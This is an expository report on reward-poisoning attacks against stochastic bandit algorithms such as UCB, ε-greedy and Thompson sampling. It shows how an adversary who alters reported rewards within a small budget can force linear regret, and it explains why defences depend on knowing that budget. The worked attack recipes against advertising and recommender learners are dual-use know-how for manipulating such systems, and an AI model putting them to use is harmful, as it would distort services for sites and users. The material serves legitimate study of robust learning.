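# How a limited attack budget can force linear regret on stochastic bandit algorithms

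## What is a stochastic bandit, and what can the attacker do to it?

A stochastic bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice with limited feedback. In each of T rounds, a learning algorithm (the learner) picks one of K options and receives a random reward, but it doesn't find out what reward the other options would have given. It tries to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to identify the best option without using too many rounds on the rest. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing which of several machines to play next has the same problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the study of such problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson about choosing which treatment the next patient in a clinical trial should get. Today bandit algorithms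 are used mainly online, and *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes them as widely adopted in recommender systems and online advertising.

The usual algorithms treat the rewards they receive as genuine. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed the first attacks on two popular ones in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. They proved that someone who can alter rewards before the learner receives them can make the learner pick an inferior option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with total alterations that grow only logarithmically in T. Researchers have since looked for defences and for limits that apply to any defence.

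### Arms, gaps and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses choosing advertisements as one of its examples to introduce the model. A visitor opens a web page, the algorithm displays one of several advertisements, and the site earns money if the visitor clicks. Suppose there are ten advertisements and each click is worth 1. One advertisement draws clicks from 10% of the visitors who see it, and each of the other nine draws clicks from 5%. These rates are high for real advertising, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The algorithm does not know the rates.

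Each advertisement is an arm, and choosing it is a pull of that arm. Arm k has a mean reward μₖ, here 0.10 or 0.05, and each pull yields an independent draw from the same distribution. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The horizon T is the number of rounds. An arm's gap is the best mean minus its own, Δₖ = μ⋆ − μₖ, so each of the nine inferior advertisements has a gap of 0.05. This model simplifies real ad placement, where, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, the pool of advertisements changes over time and a site may cap how often it displays each one.

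Regret measures how much reward the learner gave up by not always choosing the best arm. There are two versions. Pseudo-regret compares means:

pseudo-regret = T·μ⋆ − E[sum of the means of the chosen arms] = Σₖ Δₖ·E[Nₖ],

where Nₖ is the number of times the learner pulled arm k and E stands for the expected value. The right-hand form is the useful one, because it turns any question about regret into a question about how often the learner pulls each inferior arm. Realised regret compares what actually happened. It takes the arm whose rewards over this particular run of T rounds would have added up to the most, and subtracts what the learner collected. (Usage varies. Slivkins writes "realized regret" for T·μ⋆ minus the means of the chosen arms, before taking any expectation.)

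Pseudo-regret and realised regret can differ even when the learner does nothing wrong. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of arms that are all fair coins, where pseudo-regret is zero because every choice is equally good. But with two such coins and a million rounds, the luckier coin will on average show about 280 more heads than the expected half million, and realised regret counts that luck as a loss. Such fluctuations are of order √T, which is why Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi say that in general no bound on expected realised regret can beat √T, while pseudo-regret can be logarithmic. When one arm is clearly best and the horizon is long, the best arm on average is almost certain to be the best in the actual run too, so the distinction hardly matters. It also matters little for attacks, because a loss proportional to T is much larger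 than a discrepancy of order √T.

What matters most is how regret grows with T, and for this there is standard shorthand. A quantity is O(f) if it is at most a constant times f once T is large, and Ω(f) if it is at least a constant times f. The notation Õ(f) means the same as O(f) except that it also leaves out logarithmic factors, so that √(KT log T) is Õ(√(KT)). For the ten advertisements, with constants left out, the usual growth rates come to this:

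| Rounds T | Logarithmic: ln T / Δ summed over the nine inferior arms | Square root: √(KT) | Linear: an inferior arm in every round, ΔT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2,500 | about 3,200 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | about 3,300 | about 32,000 | 5 million |
| 10 billion | about 4,100 | about 316,000 | 500 million |

From the top row to the bottom, the horizon grows ten-thousandfold, while logarithmic regret grows by about two thirds and square-root regret a hundredfold. In both cases the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and in this sense the algorithm has learned. Linear regret grows as fast as the horizon, so the site still loses 0.05 clicks per visitor after ten billion visitors, the same as at the start.

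### How the standard algorithms choose

The simplest algorithm in wide use is ε-greedy. With probability ε it pulls an arm at random, and otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. If ε never changes, regret is linear. For example, with ε = 0.1 and ten advertisements, the algorithm keeps showing random ads to a tenth of visitors. Nine in ten of those ads are inferior, so the loss never drops below 0.0045 per round. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proved that regret becomes logarithmic if ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the current round. However, this schedule requires a lower bound on the smallest gap, and in the paper's simulations performance deteriorated quickly when the algorithm was badly tuned. A schedule in Slivkins's book, in which ε falls roughly as t^(−1/3), doesn't require that bound,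 but its regret is higher, of order T^(2/3).

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, has no random exploration at all. In round t it computes an index for every arm and pulls the arm whose index is highest. In the version by Auer and colleagues, known as UCB1, the index is

(average reward of arm k so far) + √(2 ln t / Nₖ).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Around the millionth round, it is about 0.53 for an advertisement with only 100 displays and about 0.05 for one with 10,000. An arm can therefore have a high index because its average reward is high or because the algorithm has rarely tried it, and both are good reasons to pull it. Auer and colleagues showed that UCB1 pulls an inferior arm at most 8 ln T / Δₖ² times on average, plus a small constant. After that many pulls, the arm's bonus is less than half its gap. Its index can then exceed the best arm's only if one of the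 two averages differs from its true mean by more than its own bonus, which is extremely unlikely when the rewards are uncorrupted. For the ten advertisements and a million rounds, the formula gives a limit of about 44,000 displays of each inferior one and a total regret of about 20,000. That is eight times the figure in the table, which leaves out the constant, but still well below 50,000.

Successive elimination keeps a list of remaining arms. In each round, it pulls every arm on the list once, updates the averages, and gives each arm a confidence interval of its average plus or minus √(2 ln T / Nₖ). If one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the algorithm permanently removes the lower arm. A suboptimal arm can therefore survive only while its interval overlaps the best arm's, which requires the interval widths to be at least comparable to its gap Δₖ. This also limits the arm to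 at most about ln T / Δₖ² pulls. Each pull adds Δₖ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about ln T / Δₖ in total.

Slivkins proves the same two guarantees for UCB1 and successive elimination. Clean regret, the regret when nobody attacks, is of order Σₖ log T / Δₖ, summed over the inferior arms, and also of order √(KT log T) whatever the gaps are. The second bound follows from the first by splitting the arms at a gap threshold g. Arms with gaps below g add at most g regret per round, or gT in all. Arms with larger gaps contribute at most about log T / g each, or K log T / g together. Setting g = √(K log T / T) makes these two totals equal, and their sum is then of order √(KT log T). The logarithmic bound is better when the gaps are wide and the horizon is long. When the gaps are tiny, dividing by Δₖ makes it too large to be useful, and the square-root bound is better.

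Neither guarantee can be improved much. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, and no algorithm can guarantee better than Ω(√(KT)) across all possible gaps. These algorithms perform well because they stop trying inferior arms early. They give each advertisement a limited trial, and the result determines nearly all their later choices.

### The attack

The attacker sits between the website and its algorithm. Jun and colleagues set the game up this way, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same order of play in their work on defences, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Each round runs as follows.

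1. The learner pulls an arm.
2. The arm yields its true reward.
3. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and what the true reward was.
4. The attacker decides what number to report. It may be the true reward or something else.
5. The learner receives the reported number and nothing more, and updates its averages accordingly.

Write X(t) for the true reward of the chosen arm in round t and X̃(t) for the reported one. The attacker's total spending is the sum of the absolute changes,

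Σₜ |X(t) − X̃(t)|,

and the attack budget C is the upper limit on that sum. Turning a click into a non-click costs 1. Leaving a report alone costs nothing, and so do all the arms that the learner did not pull. A budget of 1,000 would pay for erasing 1,000 clicks, or for shaving 0.05 off 20,000 reports. The second option makes no sense for a signal that can only be 0 or 1, but the basic model lets the attacker report any number at all. Restrictions on this come up later, as does the weaker adversary who must commit to changes before knowing which arm the learner will pull; the literature usually calls that corruption.

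The attacker usually wants the learner to choose a particular inferior arm, called the target arm. Jun and colleagues consider an attack successful if the learner pulls the target arm in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. In Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019), the attacker aims to make the learner's regret linear at a cost that grows more slowly than T.

The attacker in both papers starts without knowing the mean rewards, but can estimate them from better data than the learner has, because the attacker sees the true rewards in step 3. Liu and Shroff's attacker also doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner is running.

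In this report, regret is calculated from the true rewards. If the attacker wipes a click from the record, the advertiser has still paid for it, so the site loses nothing in that round. Some authors calculate regret from the altered rewards instead. Wang and colleagues note that this changes regret by at most 2C, because altering rewards by C in total can change the learner's total reward by at most C and the total for the arm it is compared with by at most C. When the budget is far smaller than T, regret that is linear under one convention is therefore linear under both.

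### Where the reward signal is exposed

Jun and colleagues had in mind large online services, which choose arms, log rewards and update the algorithm in separate places. The service has to match each click to the advertisement that produced it, then send the pair to the module that updates the algorithm. An intruder at either step sees both the arm and the reward, as the protocol requires. Liu and Shroff also describe a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its algorithm at night, so an intruder could rewrite a whole day's records at once.

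Outsiders can also tamper with the reward signal. Wang and colleagues mention botnets that generate fake clicks on chosen articles, and floods of junk traffic against particular servers in a content delivery network, where the reward is the server's measured performance. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star ratings. Fake reviews fit the protocol more loosely. A paid reviewer adds a false record without changing the true ones, must stay within one to five stars, and usually pushes a product up, whereas most published attacks push its competitors down. The five steps describe someone inside the data pipeline, which is about the strongest position an attacker on rewards can have.

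### The puzzle

The budget still limits the attacker. In the example of ten advertisements with a million visitors, a budget of C = 1,000 equals √T. The best advertisement would earn about 100,000 clicks if every visitor saw it, so the attacker can erase at most 1% of them. If the learner still ends up showing an advertisement with a 5% click rate to nearly everyone, the site loses close to 50,000 clicks, about fifty times as many as the attacker falsified.

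By the 2C rule, regret would still be at least about 48,000 if it were measured on the altered rewards. The loss must therefore come from the learner's own choices, and most of it must arise in rounds where the attacker changed little or nothing. The number of clicks lost per falsified click also grows with the horizon. With ten billion visitors and a budget of √T = 100,000, the same behaviour would lose about 500 million clicks, or 5,000 for every one falsified.

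## Why is a budget of about √T enough to cause linear regret?

To keep its regret low, a learner must rarely pull arms that look bad. If an attacker makes the best arm look bad, the learner rarely pulls that arm too, so it gets few reports that could correct the mistake. The attacker only has to falsify those few reports. In all the other rounds, the learner receives true rewards from inferior arms, and its regret grows without the attacker falsifying anything.

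Suppose UCB1 chooses among the ten advertisements for a million visitors, while an attacker erases every click on the best one and changes nothing else. In the data UCB1 receives, the best advertisement has no clicks and the other nine have click rates of 5%. UCB1 still displays the best advertisement occasionally, because its uncertainty bonus keeps growing with ln t, but only when that bonus alone exceeds the indices of the other nine. A calculation from the index formula gives about 6,400 such displays in a million rounds. At a true click rate of 10%, the attacker erases about 640 clicks and the site loses about 49,700. Without the attack, the same calculation gives a loss of about 4,000.

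Most of the attacker's spending comes early. In the second half of the run, UCB1 shows the best advertisement to only about 1,300 of 500,000 visitors. The attacker erases about 130 clicks in that time, while the site loses about 25,000 clicks. So a budget of √T = 1,000 is more than enough in this example.

The same tactic works on learners that choose actions at random. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes an attacker who does nothing in most rounds and uses its budget only when the learner draws an action it rarely samples. A false report does the most damage in these rounds because rare observations carry a large weight in the learner's estimate.

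### The attack by someone who knows the means

Hiding the best arm is enough to cause linear regret. An attacker who wants to promote one particular target arm must also make every other arm look worse than the target. Jun and colleagues describe the simplest way to do this, which they call the oracle attack because it requires knowledge of the true means. When the learner pulls the target arm, the attacker does nothing. When the learner pulls any other arm i, the attacker lowers the reported reward by

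μᵢ − μ_target + ε,

or leaves it alone if that number is negative. Here ε is a small positive margin (unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy). Every non-target arm then appears to have a mean at least ε below the target's.

From the learner's side, this is an ordinary bandit problem without an attacker, in which the target arm really is the best. Whatever regret guarantee the learner has for ordinary problems therefore applies, and it now works in the attacker's favour, because it limits how often the learner can pull anything except the target. The expected cost of the attack is the reduction per pull times the number of pulls:

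cost = Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ_target + ε) · E[Nᵢ],

summed over the arms that need lowering. If the learner's clean regret is logarithmic, each E[Nᵢ] is of order log T, and so is the total cost.

The same reasoning gives a bound for any learner. Let R be its clean regret over T rounds and let Δ be the gap of the target arm. In the altered problem, each lowered arm sits exactly ε below the target, so every pull of such an arm adds ε to the learner's apparent regret. That regret cannot exceed R, which allows at most R/ε pulls in all. Each one costs the attacker at most Δ + ε. The whole attack therefore costs at most

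(Δ + ε) · R/ε = (1 + Δ/ε) · R.

With a margin equal to the gap, the cost is at most 2R. The horizon T enters only through R.

Raising the target's rewards would take far more manipulation than lowering its competitors'. Jun and colleagues point out that a successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round, so an attacker who inflates its reward must do so in nearly every round too. In the advertising example, lifting a 5% click rate above 10% for almost a million displays would take about 50,000 fake clicks. Erasing every click on the other nine advertisements means removing about 4,500 clicks, again by a calculation from UCB1's index, and leaves the target with roughly 919,000 displays. This is more than the 640 clicks needed to hide the best advertisement because the attacker must also suppress eight mediocre ones.

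A wider margin ε uses more of the budget on each false report, but the learner stops pulling the attacked arms sooner. For UCB, the number of pulls falls roughly as 1/ε². Jun and colleagues calculate that, when the attacker knows T in advance, the best margin against UCB grows like √log T, and the attack needs a total budget of order K√log T. At that margin, the false reports eventually fall far below any reward the arms could really produce. An attacker who doesn't know the means has to estimate them during the attack, which requires a larger budget but doesn't change the conclusion for the standard algorithms.

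### Two worlds that look the same

The bound of 2R does not depend on how the learner works, which suggests that no design can avoid it. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved this for every algorithm that doesn't know the attack budget. Their paper concerns linear bandits, in which the arms' mean rewards depend on shared parameters, but the proof compares two possible worlds and needs only two arms with fixed rewards and no noise.

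| | World 1 (no attack) | World 2 (attack) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of arm 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| True reward of arm 2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Reported reward of arm 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Reported reward of arm 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Best arm | arm 1 | arm 2 |
| Cost to the attacker per pull of arm 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

In world 1, each pull of arm 2 adds 1/8 to the learner's regret. If the learner guarantees a clean regret of at most R, it can therefore pull arm 2 at most 8R times.

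In world 2, arm 2 is the better arm, but the attacker reports 1/8 instead of 3/8 whenever the learner pulls it. The learner's first choice is the same in both worlds because it has seen nothing yet. The same choice produces the same report, so the learner makes the same choices in all T rounds. It therefore pulls arm 2 at most 8R times in world 2 as well. The attacker changes the reward by 1/4 on each of these pulls, for a total of at most 2R, which is within its budget.

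The learner spends the remaining rounds, at least T − 8R of them, on arm 1, and in world 2 each of those costs 1/8. Its regret is at least

(T − 8R)/8.

As long as R is at most T/16, this is at least T/16, which is linear in T.

If the learner has a clean regret of R = 1,000 over a million rounds, it pulls arm 2 at most 8,000 times in world 1. A budget of 2,000 is enough for 8,000 false reports in world 2. The learner then pulls arm 1 at least 992,000 times, so its regret is at least 124,000, or 62 per unit of attack budget.

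This is the same attack as the one with known means. In world 2, arm 1 is the target, its gap and the margin are both 1/8, and the attack needs a budget of at most 2R. The proof also shows why the learner cannot defend itself. It receives exactly the reports it would receive in world 1, where there is no attack and giving up on arm 2 is right because that arm is inferior. A learner that kept exploring arm 2 would do better in world 2 but would exceed its regret guarantee in world 1.

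Noise in the rewards doesn't help the learner either. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that the argument extends easily to Gaussian noise. The attacker can subtract 1/4 and leave the noise unchanged, so the reports have the same distribution in both worlds. If the rewards are clicks, the attacker can erase some at random instead. For example, if 3/8 of visitors click on arm 2, erasing each click with probability 2/3 makes the reports look exactly like those of an arm with a click rate of 1/8. This again changes the reward by an average of 1/4 per pull.

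Wang and colleagues state the general rule: if an algorithm has regret R without an attack, some attack with a budget of order R can force linear regret. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a related result for all algorithms whose regret without an attack grows more slowly than T, including those designed for rewards that have no fixed means. An attacker can make any of these algorithms choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, using a total budget that also grows more slowly than T.

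The √T comes from the best regret bound that a learner can guarantee without an attack, whatever the gaps between the arms' mean rewards. With K arms, this bound is about √(KT), which is of order √T for fixed K, up to logarithmic factors. The budget that forces linear regret on such a learner is of the same order. A learner with a weaker guarantee, such as T^(3/4), may withstand a larger budget, but it has higher regret when nobody attacks.

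### More arms make the attack cheaper

With K arms, the learner must divide its exploration among K − 1 inferior arms, so at least one gets no more than an average share. The attacker can choose to hide that arm. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) extended the two-world proof in this way in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. The following calculation adapts theirs, using gaps of 1/4 instead of 1/8.

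In world 1, arm 1 pays 1/2 and all the others pay 1/4. A clean regret of R allows at most 4R pulls of inferior arms in total. Some inferior arm, call it arm j, therefore receives at most 4R/(K − 1) pulls. In world 2, arm j really pays 3/4, and the attacker reports 1/4 whenever the learner pulls it. Each false report costs 1/2, so a budget of

2R/(K − 1)

is enough to hide arm j until the end. Every pull of another arm now loses at least 1/4. The size of the gap does not affect the budget. Doubling it doubles the price of a false report but halves the number of pulls that the learner can afford.

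If the clean regret is R = √(KT), the budget is 2√(KT)/(K − 1), or about 2√(T/K) when K is large. For ten arms and a million rounds, R is about 3,162. Some inferior arm gets at most 1,405 pulls, so the attacker needs about 703. The learner's regret in world 2 is then at least 249,600. With a hundred arms, the clean regret rises to 10,000, but the least-pulled inferior arm gets at most about 404 pulls, so the necessary budget falls to about 202. These figures leave out the constants and logarithms in the guarantees of actual algorithms. If a learner's clean regret is five times √(KT), the calculated budget is also five times as large.

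In general, the attacker cannot force linear regret with a budget much smaller than √(T/K). Wang and colleagues describe a learner whose regret stays at Õ(√(KT)) for every budget up to order √(T/K), so the calculation is correct for that learner up to logarithmic factors.

The argument needs one more step for learners that choose at random, because the clean guarantee usually limits their expected number of pulls, and the actual number may be higher in an unlucky run. He and colleagues handle this with Markov's inequality, which implies that a nonnegative quantity is less than twice its average with probability at least one half. In the calculation above, the learner therefore pulls arm j fewer than 8R/(K − 1) times in at least half of all runs, and the attacker covers all those runs by doubling the budget to 4R/(K − 1). If the learner uses the same random numbers in both worlds, it again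 makes the same choices in both. For ten arms and a million rounds, a budget of about 1,405 then forces an expected regret of at least 124,600. This is half the earlier figure because the calculation counts no loss in the other runs. When the clean guarantee holds with high probability instead of on average, as in the theorem by Bogunovic and colleagues, the original budget is enough and the linear regret occurs with the same high probability.

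### Why logarithmic regret is even easier to exploit

The two-world proof uses only the learner's regret in world 1, where the gap is a fixed 1/8. In that world, an algorithm such as UCB1 pulls arm 2 only O(log T) times, so the attacker needs only O(log T) false reports.

The bound by Auer and colleagues implies that UCB1 pulls the inferior arm at most about 7,100 times over a million rounds with a gap of 1/8. A budget of 1,770 covers all of these pulls at 1/4 each. Over ten billion rounds, the limit rises to about 11,800 pulls and the budget to 2,950, while the regret in world 2 grows to about 1.25 billion. If a learner used its full allowance of √T regret in world 1, the attacker would need a budget of up to 200,000 over the same ten billion rounds.

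*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, expected alterations of order log T are enough to force linear regret on any algorithm whose regret is logarithmic without an attack. It also shows that UCB keeps its regret sublinear against any attack of smaller order. The attacker needs an even smaller budget if it can report arbitrarily bad rewards. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) reduced the budget needed against UCB to about √log T by reporting a few rewards so low that the learner almost never pulls that arm again.

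Algorithms that perform well without an attack are therefore more vulnerable to this kind of attack. The fewer reports an algorithm needs to reach a decision about an arm, the fewer the attacker has to falsify. As Wang and colleagues point out, this rules out any regret guarantee for an unknown budget C that consists of a power of log T plus a power of C. When C is a power of log T, such a guarantee would bound regret by a power of log T, even though that budget is already large enough to make regret linear.

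### What the theorem requires

If a learner doesn't know the attack budget and guarantees a clean regret of at most R on every bandit problem, then on at least one bandit problem, some attack with a budget of order R makes its regret linear.

The clean guarantee has to cover every problem because the learner is not told which one it faces. A learner that always pulls arm 2, regardless of the reported rewards, has no regret in world 2, and no attack on the rewards can change that. But in world 1 its regret grows by 1/8 every round, so it has no useful clean guarantee and the theorem does not apply to it. An attack can mislead a learner in world 2 only if that learner performs well in world 1.

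The theorem guarantees linear regret on at least one problem, but others may be safe. Suppose that reported rewards cannot be negative, that the best arm gives a reward of 1/2, and that all other arms give 0. The attacker can make the best arm look as bad as the rest but no worse. A learner that divides its pulls evenly among arms that look equal will pull the best arm in T/K rounds, so hiding it takes a budget of T/(2K), which is linear in T. The two-world construction avoids this difficulty by leaving room below the best arm's reward. The attack with known means also avoids it, provided that the altered rewards stay within the range that the learner's guarantee covers. That attack then works on any problem with an inferior arm, so an attacker can usually do more than the theorem guarantees.

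The problem may also depend on the learner. In the version with K arms, the attacker hides an arm that this particular learner rarely pulls in world 1. Someone who knows the algorithm can find that arm by simulating the algorithm in world 1. The proof does not provide one fixed attack that defeats every learner on the same problem with a budget of 2R/(K − 1).

### Why knowing the budget helps

The proof first fixes the learner's clean regret R and then gives the attacker a budget of 2R. This order requires the learner to behave the same way whatever the budget is, so the proof does not cover a learner that knows the budget C and adjusts its caution to it.

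In the two worlds, a budget of 2,000 allows at most 8,000 false reports about arm 2. A learner that knows this limit can alternate between the arms until it has pulled arm 2 8,001 times. In world 2, at least one of those reports must be the true 3/8, which reveals the deception. So if all 8,001 reports are 1/8, the learner is in world 1 and can safely stay with arm 1. In either world, the learner pulls the wrong arm about 8,000 times and loses 1/8 each time, so the test adds about 1,000, or C/2, to its regret. With a budget of 20,000, the test would add about 10,000, still a small part of the 125,000 that the learner would lose by choosing the wrong arm throughout.

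The known-budget guarantees follow the same pattern, with added regret that grows in proportion to C. For a fixed number of arms, Bogunovic and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T + C log T, up to smaller factors, which is sublinear even for budgets far above √T. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* also finds that its known-budget bound stays sublinear when the budget is of order √T, which is enough to cause linear regret for a learner that doesn't know the budget. The learner needs only an upper limit on C, although too high an estimate makes it more cautious than necessary.

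Underestimating the attack budget is dangerous. The learner that stops after 8,001 pulls is safe against a budget of 2,000, but a budget of 2,001 allows 8,004 false reports, enough to deceive it for the rest of the run. Its clean regret R in world 1 is about 1,000, so the budget that defeats it is about 2R, as the theorem predicts.

A learner that does not know C therefore cannot guarantee regret of order √T + C. At a budget of 2√T, that guarantee would mean regret of order √T, but the two worlds force regret of at least T/16. Bogunovic and colleagues conclude that if the first term stays near √T, the attack term must reach order T by the time C reaches order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The smallest power of C that does so is C².

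## How cheaply can widely used algorithms be attacked?

An attacker would rarely know the true click rate of every advertisement, but can estimate the rates during the attack. Jun and colleagues used such estimates to attack ε-greedy and UCB. Liu and Shroff designed an attack that doesn't depend on which algorithm the learner runs, and Zuo found an attack on UCB that succeeds with close to the smallest possible total change to the rewards.

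### Guessing how much to subtract

The simplest attack subtracts a fixed amount A from every reward reported for a non-target arm. Jun and colleagues proved that, against a learner with logarithmic regret, this works if and only if A is larger than the target's gap. As in the attack with known means, the learner then pulls the other arms only about log T times, so the total amount subtracted is of order A log T.

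If A is too small, the attacker uses up a large budget and does no harm. Suppose the best arm has a mean reward of 1, the target has a mean of 0, and the attacker subtracts 0.8 from each reward the best arm gives. The best arm still appears better, at 0.2 on average, so the learner keeps pulling it. Over 10,000 rounds, the attacker subtracts close to 8,000 in total. Jun and colleagues simulated this problem with reductions of 0.8 and 1.2. At 1.2, the learner pulled the target almost every time, and the total subtracted grew only logarithmically. A very large A would avoid the first problem, but the attacker would then subtract more than necessary from every arm whose mean is only slightly above the target's.

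Raising the target's rewards by 1.2 in the same problem would take an attack budget of about 12,000, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in nearly every round. However, Zeng and colleagues show that an attacker who can only add valid-looking records before the learner starts may have to promote the target to minimize the budget.

### The attack on ε-greedy

Outside its random rounds, ε-greedy pulls the arm with the highest average reward. The attacker therefore only has to keep the target's average above all the others. In the attack by Jun and colleagues, the target's rewards stay genuine. Whenever the learner pulls another arm i, the attacker lowers the report just enough to ensure that, in the learner's data,

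average of arm i ≤ average of the target − 2β(N),

where N is the number of times the learner has pulled the target. If the average of arm i is already low enough, the attacker changes nothing.

The term β(N) allows for chance. The attacker compares averages, not true means, and the target's average may have been lucky so far. The definition is

β(N) = σ √( (2/N) · ln(π²KN² / 3δ) ),

where σ measures the noise in a single reward and δ is the risk of failure that the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average of every arm stays within β(N) of its mean after every number of pulls N. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean. For one arm and one value of N, the inequality limits the chance of a larger error to 6δ/(π²KN²). Adding these chances over all N and all K arms gives δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.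 With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, β is about 0.33 after one pull, 0.054 after a hundred and 0.007 after ten thousand.

The attacker leaves a gap of 2β because the target's average can fall by that much. Suppose the learner last pulled arm i when the target had N pulls. The target's average was then at most β(N) above its mean, and later it can be at most β(N) below, since β shrinks as pulls accumulate. The average can therefore drop by at most 2β(N), so the target still has the highest average. The average of arm i does not change until the learner pulls that arm again, when the attacker can readjust it.

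So the learner pulls the target in every round that isn't random. The cost depends on how many random pulls the other arms receive and on how far the attacker has to lower each one. Write Lᵢ for the lead of arm i over the target, μᵢ − μ_target, or zero if the target is better. (For the best arm, this equals the target's gap.) On average, each pull of arm i costs at most Lᵢ plus an allowance for chance of β(Nᵢ) + 3β(N). With the usual schedule, ε = cK/t for some constant c, each arm receives about c ln T random pulls. The whole attack then costs about

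c · ln T · Σᵢ Lᵢ,

plus a term of order σK√log T, ignoring log log factors. The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule.

Jun and colleagues tested this on two arms with normally distributed rewards, a gap of 0.1, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the inferior arm 9,994 times under attack and only 6 times without one. At this exploration rate, each arm gets only about four random pulls in 10,000 rounds, plus one at the start. The attack doesn't change that exploration, but it reverses which arm the learner exploits in the remaining rounds. In other runs of 100,000 rounds, the total change the attacker made to the rewards grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the gap was wider.

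### The attack on UCB

UCB also adds its uncertainty bonus to each average, so an arm with a low average can still have the highest index. Jun and colleagues use a version with a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / Nᵢ), which suits rewards with any noise level. Their attacker keeps the same condition as before but adds a margin m:

average of arm i ≤ average of the target − 2β(N) − m.

The learner will return to arm i only if the arm's bonus, 3σ√(ln t / Nᵢ), exceeds m, so it stops returning once the arm has about 9σ² ln t / m² pulls. The theorem's exact limit is 2 + 9σ² ln T / m² pulls for each non-target arm.

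If m is about σ, the attack needs a budget of order (Σᵢ Lᵢ + Kσ) log T. If the attacker knows the horizon, the best margin is of order σ√log T, as in the attack with known means. The limit on pulls per arm is then constant, and the required budget falls to order Kσ√log T, plus a contribution from the leads that does not grow with T.

Zuo describes a simple version of the attack for a known horizon T. The learner begins by pulling every arm once. In this first pass, the attacker reports a reward for each non-target arm that puts it slightly more than 3σ√ln T below the target. An arm pulled once has a bonus of 3σ√ln t, which stays smaller than this gap through round T. With high probability, the learner never pulls the non-target arms again, so the attacker needs only one false report for each of them. For σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, the gap is about 1.2. Squaring the horizon, to a hundred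 trillion rounds, raises it only to about 1.7.

The simulations by Jun and colleagues show the same effect. In a run of ten million rounds with two arms, UCB pulled the target in all but 2 rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without the attack. Their attack doesn't alter the first pull of any arm, so the attacker falsified at most one of the ten million reports. In general, they found that the total reduction in reported rewards rose sharply near the beginning and then grew slowly, because the first reductions push the other arm's average down so far that the target has the highest index for many rounds.

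### An attack that does not depend on the algorithm

Both of these attacks exploit a known selection rule. Liu and Shroff go back to the idea of subtracting a fixed amount, but estimate the amount from the true rewards. When the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

(true average of arm i) − (true average of the target) + β(Nᵢ) + β(N),

or nothing if this is negative. With high probability, the result is larger than the arm's lead Lᵢ, so the arm's altered mean is below the target's.

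Their theorem shows that if the learner's regret is logarithmic with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the attacker can make it pull the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, using a total budget of order Σᵢ (Lᵢ + 4β(1)) log T. The term 4β(1) is there because the attacker doesn't know the means and has to estimate them. In their simulations, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.25, more than the largest lead discussed so far. This is the worst case, and the excess shrinks as the attacker's estimates improve.

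Liu and Shroff ran the attack against ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling for 100,000 rounds, with two arms and 100 trials per setting. (Thompson sampling draws a random number for each arm from a bell curve centred on the arm's average, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. The curve is narrower for arms with more pulls.) The attack worked on all three algorithms, and it needed a larger budget when the gap between the arms was larger. It needed a slightly larger budget than the specialised attack by Jun and colleagues against ε-greedy, and a much larger one against UCB.

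The proof also has a problem. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, point out that the altered rewards do not come from a fixed distribution, because the amount subtracted changes with the estimates. The theorem relies on the learner's regret guarantee, which assumes fixed distributions and may not hold for these rewards.

As β shrinks, each new report makes the lowered arm look more like the target, so UCB tends to keep pulling it. A rough calculation with UCB's index suggests that the number of these pulls grows about as T^0.56. If so, the attack still succeeds because its cost grows more slowly than T, but that cost is not logarithmic. Liu and Shroff consider their simulations consistent with the logarithmic bound, though 100,000 rounds is a short run for distinguishing the two growth rates when the constants are unknown.

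Garcelon and colleagues repair the argument for problems in which all mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target's is above 0. Their attacker replaces every reward from a non-target arm with independent noise of mean zero. The altered rewards then have fixed distributions, so the reasoning behind the attack with known means applies to any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, and the total change the attacker makes to the rewards also grows more slowly than T. This attack is less efficient when other arms beat the target by small margins, because it removes an arm's entire mean reward even if the margin is only 0.01.

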